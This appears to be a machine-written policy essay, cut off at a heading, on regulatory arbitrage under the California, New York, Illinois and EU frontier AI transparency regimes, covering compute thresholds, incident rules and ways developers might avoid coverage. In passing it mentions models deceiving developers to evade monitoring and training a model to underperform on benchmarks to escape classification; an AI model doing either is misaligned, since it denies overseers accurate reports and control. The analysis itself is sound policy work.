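# Is the risk of regulatory arbitrage under frontier AI transparency laws overstated?

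## The frontier AI transparency laws and whom they bind

Frontier AI transparency laws require developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to disclose how they assess and limit the risk of severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable rules. The four regimes overlap heavily, but their differences create an opening for regulatory arbitrage, in which a company changes where or how it does business to fall under a lighter rule while its activity stays much the same. How much a company could gain depends first on what the laws require and which developers they cover.

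The state laws require a developer to publish how it manages catastrophic risk, follow what it has published, and report serious incidents to the authorities. They do not require a license or any other official approval before the developer releases a model.

### Why lawmakers count computation and revenue

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes a long-running dispute over whether AI regulation should apply to models or to their uses. Advocates of use-based rules want to spare developers from licensing and technical standards, while advocates of model-based rules would rather place the burden on a few developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology. The transparency laws take the model-based approach, so they need a test for which models they cover.

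"Frontier" loosely means the most capable models of the day, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. Lawmakers therefore used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so a developer cannot keep a model under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. California's threshold is a thousand times the 10^23 operations that the European Commission's *General FAQ* associates with a model of about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

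SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold is simple, and developers can apply it in advance because they plan the size of a training run. It is harder for outsiders to verify, since they usually have to estimate the figure. Compute is also only a proxy for danger. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation might then be needed.

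According to the same findings, legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, so the heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main civil penalty in all three states applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that failed to report a serious incident would break the law but would not face that penalty.

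### Three state laws with a common core

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law centers on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois copied this definition.

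A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability levels at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its security against theft of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must also follow its framework, which makes its voluntary commitments enforceable. However, SB 53 does not specify how demanding those commitments must be, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

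The second document is the transparency report, due before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card, the report on tests and safeguards that many developers already publish with a model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe and justify the redactions.

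"Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a model kept inside the company doesn't trigger a transparency report. Instead, California requires large developers to confidentially send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Frontier developers of every size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow. Theft of a model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Whether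 an incident is reported would therefore depend largely on how the developer interprets these conditions.

New York's RAISE Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The frameworks and transparency reports in the two states are now very nearly the same, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same ten topics as California's law, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them, a phrase that California's text lacks.

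The New York and California laws differ more in other respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights the deadline for reporting incidents, which in New York is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of supervision. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law and can write rules, including additional reporting requirements, so New York's requirements could become stricter without a new statute. The RAISE Act has no counterpart to California's whistleblower protections.

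New York's RAISE Act is also the most explicit about geography. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. SB 53 has no such clause. It defines a frontier developer by the models it has trained and does not mention where it trained them.

Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI transparency law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The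 auditor sees unredacted documents, judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's transparency section, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Illinois staggers its other duties. The framework requirement also begins in 2028, while incident reports (within 72 hours, as in New York), whistleblower protections and an annually renewed disclosure statement begin on 1 January 2027. The clause on transparency reports sets no later date, so it too appears to apply from the start of 2027, a year before companies must have the framework that those reports are supposed to draw on. This gap should make little practical difference to companies that already have a framework under California law.

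Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states and across the country. That description fits the definitions and the published documents well, but it fits the deadlines and audits less well. The standard depends on Congress leaving the state laws in place, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

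### The European Union's rules

A company becomes subject to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models when it "places" a model on the EU market, and providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "placing" broadly to include providing access through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or a finished application. It also includes purely internal use if the model is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the Union. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will enforce the Act based on them.

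Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, though some open-source models are exempt from part of this. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable general-purpose models, have further duties, with no open-source exemption. They must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. These systemic risks extend beyond the risks in the American laws. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights alongside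 weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. No state agency has a comparable power. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

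Because the Act states these duties in general terms, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can follow the Code to demonstrate compliance. According to European Commission guidance, those that follow the safety and security chapter file a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report with the Commission's AI Office. These roughly correspond to the American framework and transparency report, though the American laws require developers to publish theirs.

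The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation, but Euronews (2025) pointed out that the Act would bind it regardless. The first list included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed. A provider that does not sign must still show the Commission some other adequate means of complying with the Act.

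The obligations began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The delays that the EU adopted in 2026 apply to the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, not to these obligations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

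### Where the rules diverge

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
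| Main documents | Public framework and transparency reports; confidential summaries on internal use | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | As in California, plus a yearly disclosure statement | Technical documentation; public summary of training content; framework and model report under the Code |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay |
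| Independent yearly audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No, but the Commission can evaluate models itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

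In December 2026, only California's law and the EU's rules bind developers. Under the EU's rules, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

The compute threshold in the three state laws is ten times the European one. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to be a systemic-risk model in Europe but is not a frontier model in any of the three states. A developer that could get the performance it wanted from such a model would escape the American laws without moving its operations or leaving any market.

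The incident deadlines offer less opportunity for arbitrage. Once New York's law is in force, a company that operates there will have 72 hours to report an incident, and it will gain little from California's 15-day deadline because it will already have written the report. The difference helps only a developer that can stay out of both New York and Illinois. The same is largely true of the audit requirement, though the Illinois audit clause does not specify its territorial reach.

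On paper, the widest gap is in the fines. For a developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover, the EU maximum of 3% comes to €600 million, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation. Violations can add up, but it would take hundreds to reach the European figure. If penalties alone drove companies' choices, they would avoid the EU. The practical effect of the European maximum also depends on the AI Office's capacity to build cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

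## What regulatory arbitrage means here, and the sceptical argument in four premises

The differences between the four regimes create a risk of arbitrage only if a company can exploit them without changing its business much. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, repeats the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's example of a company that could keep its managers in check most cheaply as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. Its business stays the same and only its legal treatment changes. The plan makes sense as long as the tax saving exceeds the extra costs. Much of the sceptical case about AI is that frontier developers would save little from arbitrage and face large costs.

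A company can exploit differences between jurisdictions or between legal categories. Shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that its American headquarters, rather than its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users. The users' location and service stayed the same, but their data came under less strict privacy law. Pandora, an internet radio company, exploited legal categories by buying a terrestrial radio station so that it would count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties.

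### Four ways to reach a lighter rule

Relocation means moving a company's seat, staff or training to another jurisdiction. Pollman's example is Kazaa, a file-sharing service founded in the Netherlands. After litigation there, its founders sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. A frontier developer would gain less from such a move, because New York's law and the EU's rules also reach companies based elsewhere. Moving training abroad might still weaken at least one duty, the AI Act's requirement to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian point out in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) that it is an open question whether EU copyright law covers training outside the Union.

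Market exit means that a company stops offering any products in a jurisdiction. It fits the definition least well, since the company gives up the business that the law covers. It belongs on the list because the rest of the company continues unchanged under lighter rules, and because threats to leave are prominent in the debate. Launch withholding means that the company delays or never releases a particular model or feature in a jurisdiction. It gives up less business this way, because it keeps selling its other products there.

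In definitional avoidance, the company stays in the market but keeps a model or an event outside the law's definitions. Yew and colleagues describe several ways to do this under the AI Act. A developer could use a large model to train a smaller one that performs nearly as well but stays below 10^25 operations. It could spread training over so many devices that the total becomes very hard to measure. Since the Act also allows for classification by capability, a developer could report only the benchmarks on which its model looks unremarkable, or train the model to underperform on benchmarks. The conditions in the state laws' definition of an incident allow similar avoidance.

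Some of this conduct is hard to classify as either lawful avoidance or illegal evasion, and the legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for such cases. Under the three tests Yew and colleagues use, the conduct must comply with the letter of the law, run against its purpose, and benefit the developer. A developer that lies about its training compute fails the first test and is plainly evading the law. A developer that trains a small model because it is cheap to run has not defeated the law's purpose if the model really is less dangerous. The troubling case is a model that stays below the threshold but is as dangerous as the models above it.

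They also sort avoision by the part of the law that the company exploits:

- A company may stay outside the law's scope altogether. A developer could do this in the American states by never training a model above their compute threshold.
- It may claim an exemption. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and Yew and colleagues compare this to the research exemption in the international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year.
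- It may accept that the law applies but aim for a category with lighter duties, such as general-purpose models without systemic risk in the EU, or smaller frontier developers in the American states.

Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act and relied mostly on precedents from other fields. This gives the sceptical argument little support, because the paper appeared in June 2025, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models had begun.

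### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer releases a model in the United States in March and in the EU in May, because its lawyers need two months to finish the safety documents that it will file under the Code of Practice. The company still takes on every duty, and the delay comes from complying, so this isn't arbitrage. If the lawyers never finish and the model is never released in the EU, this becomes launch withholding. For the first few months an outsider can't tell a delay from withholding, so a simple count of late European launches will overstate the amount of arbitrage.

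A company that applies the strictest rule everywhere is also responding to differences between laws, but it is doing the opposite of arbitrage because it takes on more duties than it has to. It may do so because one procedure costs less than four, and could then return to separate procedures if one jurisdiction became much more demanding. It would also have to combine the strictest requirements from several laws, since the EU has the lowest compute threshold but only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit.

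The last case is a company that lobbies for a single lenient rule. The definition used here excludes this because the company is trying to change the law rather than arrange its business around it. Yew and colleagues also exclude lobbying, which they consider adjacent to avoision, though a successful campaign could make arbitrage unnecessary.

### Two fears with one name

Companies and their allies argue for fewer rules, warning that regulation will drive developers away or hold them back. Safety advocates warn that developers will exploit uneven rules, so they want governments to align or tighten them. Some people who wanted more regulation have also worried about developers leaving.

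For example, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose 24 authors included some who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences for developing or deploying frontier models. It listed "regulatory flight" among its uncertainties, meaning that regulation could backfire if it led companies to move to places with less onerous rules. It suggested applying the rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use. People are unlikely to move abroad for a different model, and companies want to sell to them where they are. The EU's rules largely work this way, as do some of New York's. The paper was also considering a heavier regime than the transparency laws, since a regulator that can refuse a licence can block a launch.

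*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out computing power keep records on their largest AI customers, verify their activities and sometimes cut off those that break the rules. It says the scheme needs many countries to adopt it, since AI activity could otherwise migrate to places with weaker oversight. Migration is a more plausible fear here because the scheme reaches developers through the data centers they use, and a developer can move a training run far more easily than it can move its customers. Even so, the paper's remedy is for more countries to adopt the rules.

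The industry version is harder to define, partly because later writers have described it inaccurately. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which argues against sacrificing safety rules to win an AI race, says OpenAI warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. The cited document, OpenAI's submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy dated 13 March (OpenAI, 2025), does not contain this warning. It lists among China's advantages its "ability to benefit from regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states". OpenAI's reason was that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones.

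In OpenAI's account, Chinese developers stay where they are and gain because their American competitors carry a burden that they don't. That is a complaint about unequal enforcement, and it barely counts as arbitrage, since the Chinese companies have not rearranged their operations. Abiri also describes OpenAI as objecting to "even modest" requirements, but the company's word was "burdensome". The submission asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier model security for companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the government. Its example of such a rule was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law. Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53 until six months after the submission.

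Companies have made the stronger claim elsewhere. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if EU regulations proved too onerous. He also cites OpenAI's April 2025 response to a British consultation on copyright, in which the company said that developers choose where to train models partly for ease of compliance. Anthropic, which he quotes too, warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but because of energy supply. The industry's fear is real, but in these statements no company singles out a duty to publish safety documents as a reason to leave.

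Safety advocates need to show more than that the rules differ. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, examines cases such as a financial instrument that counts as debt for tax purposes and as equity under the capital requirements for financial firms. She concludes that inconsistency is not necessarily a problem in itself. The gap between the European and American compute thresholds may likewise mean only that legislatures chose different cutoffs. That gap does harm if it lets a developer leave a serious danger unexamined or undisclosed.

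Evidence against one fear does not always count against the other. If every developer stayed in every market, the industry's predictions of departure would have been wrong, but some developers might still be designing models to fit just under a threshold. The remedies can also conflict. A weak federal law that displaced the state laws would remove the differences between states, but it would also remove the stricter state rules.

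### The four premises

The sceptical reply to both fears runs as follows:

1. The laws cover few developers.
2. Most of those developers already publish the kinds of documents that the laws require.
3. Visible evasion costs a company reputation and staff.
4. The largest markets are too valuable to leave.

Conclusion: the risk of regulatory arbitrage under frontier AI transparency laws is overstated.

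This argument is a reconstruction from several works, some of them older than the laws, that were mostly written to argue for something else.

**The laws cover few developers.** Anderljung and colleagues write that frontier AI is easier to regulate as long as building it takes resources that only a handful of actors have, and Heim and colleagues similarly want to focus oversight on a small set of customers. Both argue that regulation is practicable, which doesn't show that arbitrage will be rare. Having few developers limits how many cases there can be and lets officials and journalists watch every company, but it doesn't rule out any of the four forms. It also makes each case more serious, because if a law is meant to cover ten developers and one escapes, the law misses a tenth of its targets. There is also a circularity, because every developer that keeps its models under the threshold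 reduces the number covered and makes the premise truer.

**Most already publish the documents.** The closest argument in these works is Abiri's broader claim that well-designed regulation costs little. Much of his evidence comes from other fields, such as British financial services and environmental standards, so it applies only loosely to frontier AI. His more useful example is from China, where Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators completed a mandatory security assessment. The transparency laws require no such assessment, so a developer with its documents ready can launch at once. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. That is roughly 0.1% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The figure is not specific to frontier models, but it suggests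 that paperwork alone is a poor reason to leave.

If this premise holds, it weakens the motive for all four forms of arbitrage, but less so where the laws require more than companies already do, as with incident reports and the Illinois audits. A company may also be willing to publish a safety framework but not want a state to be able to fine it for departing from that framework.

**Visible evasion hurts a company.** Pollman asks why there isn't more regulatory arbitrage, given how many differences between laws companies could exploit. Part of her answer is "social license", the public acceptance a business needs to operate. The ride-hailing company Uber lost its London licence in 2017 partly because it had used software to hide from enforcement officers in other cities. Another part is that laws come bundled with other things a company needs, such as skilled staff and investors, so it can't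 choose a law in isolation. These constraints apply to relocation, market exit and launch withholding, which are fairly easy to see, but much less to definitional avoidance, because outsiders usually have to estimate a model's training compute. Pollman adds that the public may side with the company if it likes the product or thinks the rule excessive. For example, Europeans who can't get a new model might well blame the EU.

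**The largest markets are too valuable to leave.** Anderljung and colleagues gave this answer to regulatory flight in 2023, citing the "California Effect" and the "Brussels Effect", in which companies voluntarily follow Californian or European rules elsewhere. The premise is strongest against market exit. It also makes relocation largely pointless where the rules apply to products sold in the market, wherever the company is based. It is weaker against launch withholding, because there a company compares the cost of compliance with the revenue from one model rather than from the whole market. Yew and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same premise. They argue that companies, unwilling to give up their European revenue, will look for ways to keep it while escaping the AI Act.

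The sceptical argument is therefore weakest against definitional avoidance, which is hard to detect and doesn't require a company to leave the jurisdiction. Only the second premise does much to weaken the motive for it. As it stands, the argument is a considerably better reply to companies that threaten to leave than to safety advocates.

### What "overstated" would have to mean

The conclusion could mean that arbitrage is rare, that its effects are small, or that the transparency duties do not cause it. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

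Rarity is hard to establish by counting cases. With so few developers, even two or three cases would be a high rate, and most counts would miss definitional avoidance. The severity of the effects depends on what the public loses. Europeans lose very little when a launch arrives three weeks late. If a developer keeps a dangerous model just under the threshold and publishes no assessment of it, the public loses most of what the law was supposed to provide.

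Causation is the hardest premise to establish. A company that withholds a product from the EU may be responding to privacy, competition or copyright law, or it may be short of computing capacity. Some of those decisions would be arbitrage, but repealing the transparency duties would not lead the company to release the product. This matters most for the industry's concern, because the industry wants to remove the transparency rules, and that only helps if those rules are what keeps companies away. The size of the effect matters more for safety advocates. Arbitrage might be rare only because the laws require so little that nobody bothers to avoid them. The sceptics would then be right about the risk, but the advocates would still have good reason to want stricter laws.

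## Premise one: few developers are covered

Very few companies can afford to train a model that any of these laws would cover, which seems to support this premise. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers roughly five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no current model meets the threshold of 10^26 operations, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs.

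Those two statements contradict each other. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a frontier model. If the whole industry were several orders of magnitude short of the threshold, the law would cover nobody.

### Counting the companies

Compute estimates suggest that Brookings is wrong about the models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that xAI trained Grok-3 with 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 and dates it to February 2025, seven months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but labels that figure speculative and thinks the true one is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Even the original GPT-4 reached about a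 fifth of the threshold on these estimates.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that outside analysts put a few models over the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to cross it soon. This evidence suggests that SB 53 covered two or three companies when it passed. Brookings' estimate of five to eight makes more sense as a count of companies rich enough to join them. Microsoft's inclusion in that count is odd, because Epoch AI searched the company's releases exhaustively and listed none even at 10^25 FLOP.

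The European rules cover a larger group. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models from twelve developers. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also reach that threshold.

| Test | Source of the count | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (compute and revenue) | Brookings | Five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft |
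| Above 10^26 operations | Epoch AI, to mid-2025 | xAI; Anthropic on a speculative estimate |
| At least 10^25 operations | Epoch AI, to mid-2025 | Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu |

Epoch AI's list records training runs and has no legal force. Some of the twelve may not offer their models in the EU, and others may rebut the presumption. But Amazon and Microsoft signed the EU's Code of Practice though neither has a model on the list.

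Reports of the Commission's first information requests, in August 2026, differ on whether more than thirty companies were asked about systemic risk. Zhang Ying's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, says that letters focused on systemic risk went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than thirty other suppliers. Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a software vendor's blog post that cites a newsletter on the AI Act, says that the Commission did not name the companies it asked about model theft, outside evaluators and monitoring. It says the thirty-odd companies received a separate inquiry about copyright because they had published no summary of their training data. The second version fits the compute estimates better, because the thirty would then be mostly ordinary providers of general-purpose models, which owe the Act's lighter duties.

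The revenue test in the state laws excludes few of these developers, since Google, Meta or ByteDance would pass it on revenue from their other businesses alone. Brookings mentions a worry that companies will structure their operations to stay under $500 million in revenue. A large company can't do this by training its models in a small subsidiary, because the laws count affiliates' revenue. However, an independent laboratory with billions in investment and nothing yet to sell could train a model above 10^26 operations and owe only a smaller developer's duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

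The count will probably grow. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one), and more than 200 by 2030. But one company can develop several of these models. If developers averaged as many models each as they do on the 10^25 list, 30 models would come from about eleven developers. That is still a small group, so the premise holds as a claim about companies.

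### What outsiders can see

A small group of famous companies is easy to watch. An official can write to each one and compare its documents with its rivals'. If nine developers publish a safety report with each new model and the tenth does not, journalists will notice within days. Competitors have a motive to point out the omission, and staff who move between the companies know what normal practice looks like. A tax authority facing thousands of obscure firms has none of these advantages. The sceptics therefore have a strong case that the risk of relocation, market exit and most withheld launches is overstated.

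Training compute is much harder for outsiders to determine. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers the figure from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its central estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations. An error of that average size would put the true figure as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26, so an outsider relying on this estimate could not tell whether the model was over the American threshold.

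The method can also miss definitional avoidance because it assumes that a model with high scores took a lot of compute to train. It will therefore overestimate the compute used by a developer that gets more capability out of each operation than its competitors, and outsiders may think that developer's models are covered when they are not.

Officials have also had trouble telling whether companies comply. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported on a hearing of the California Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August 2026, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was actually complying with the law. Her committee is responsible for the subject, so her uncertainty suggests that compliance was hard to check even though the law covers few companies.

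### Covered developers with uncovered models

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that people often overestimate the compute behind Claude and that many of the models were well below 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

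SB 53 also counts compute used after initial training, so a figure for initial training alone would not settle whether these models are covered. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes later reinforcement learning. If that is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California's law, and they won't be under New York's or Illinois's laws when those take effect.

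Anthropic remains a frontier developer if at least one of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The word "most" suggests that some were. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong thread, guesses that the company's larger Mythos and Fable models are above 10^26 and that several of its Opus models are below. But a company's status as a frontier developer has limited effect, because SB 53 ties the framework, the transparency report and incident reporting to frontier models. Its definition of catastrophic risk also covers only risks from frontier models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations can't pose a catastrophic risk in the law's sense, whatever its capabilities.

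SB 53's counting rule stops a developer from lowering its total by splitting training into stages, but it does not mention the compute used by a larger model to generate training data. A recital in the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the total. A developer that distilled a large model into a small one could therefore get different totals for the small model in Europe and California. Only a court or a regulator could decide how much of the larger model's compute counts in either place.

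Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations on a model's initial training and another 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 6 × 10^25, is six times the European threshold. If the developer offers the model in the EU, it takes on the duties for models with systemic risk unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not belong in that class. The same total is only 60% of California's threshold, so the developer can release the model there without a transparency report and leave it out of its framework.

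Now suppose the developer improves the model a few months later with another 4.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total reaches 1.05 × 10^26, and the improved version needs a transparency report in California. If the developer had added only 3.9 × 10^25 operations, it would have owed nothing new. The two versions might be almost equally capable, so a developer that wants to avoid the report has a reason to stop just below the threshold. Brookings reports that some observers fear this kind of regulatory cliff.

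The developer's other duties under SB 53 depend on its other models. If it has trained another model above 10^26 operations and its revenue exceeds $500 million, it must still publish a framework, send the state its summaries on internal use and protect whistleblowers, but these duties concern only that other model. If its revenue is lower, it owes only the lighter duties, again for the other model. If it has never started to train a model above the threshold, SB 53 requires nothing of it.

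EU rules would still apply to any developer that offers the model there, which makes the American gap less serious for regulators. The public benefits less from those rules, because the main safety documents under the Code of Practice go only to the AI Office. Many developers publish system cards for such models anyway, but California can't fine them if they stop.

### Efficiency and avoidance look alike

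None of this shows that Anthropic kept its models small to escape the law. Training compute is expensive, so a company that reaches the same performance with less of it saves money and can run more experiments. IT之家, another Chinese technology site, reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

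The company's lobbying also suggests that it isn't trying to avoid the threshold. Anthropic supported SB 53 but described 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said the lower figure might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because it would cover more Claude models. A company that had designed its models to stay under the threshold would have little reason to ask lawmakers to lower it. Anthropic might have mixed motives, since a lower threshold would also burden its rivals, but it also volunteered figures that laboratories usually keep secret for competitive reasons.

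The sceptical argument is weakened because an outsider without those figures could not have told whether a developer trained a smaller model for efficiency or to avoid a transparency report. A developer that stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid the report would release the same kind of model and could also cite efficiency, which is a good reason to train a smaller model and would usually be the true one. Anthropic's statement suggests that some models below the threshold may already be as dangerous as those above it, since some of them pushed the frontier of capabilities.

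The motive may therefore not matter much to safety advocates. If algorithms keep improving, a fixed compute threshold will miss models as capable as those it once caught, even if no one tries to avoid it. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned of this in 2025. Epoch AI had the opposite concern at the time, and its report concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models above a fixed threshold or raise it. Both can happen if more models exceed the threshold while some of the most capable stay below it.

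Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would narrow the gap for a while. On Epoch AI's estimates, there would still be only about a dozen developers to consider, even before any revenue test, so California could cover many more models and still have the advantage of a short list of companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies such laws should cover among the design choices California still faces. The state could address that question in SB 53's yearly review of definitions.

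### Models that stay in-house

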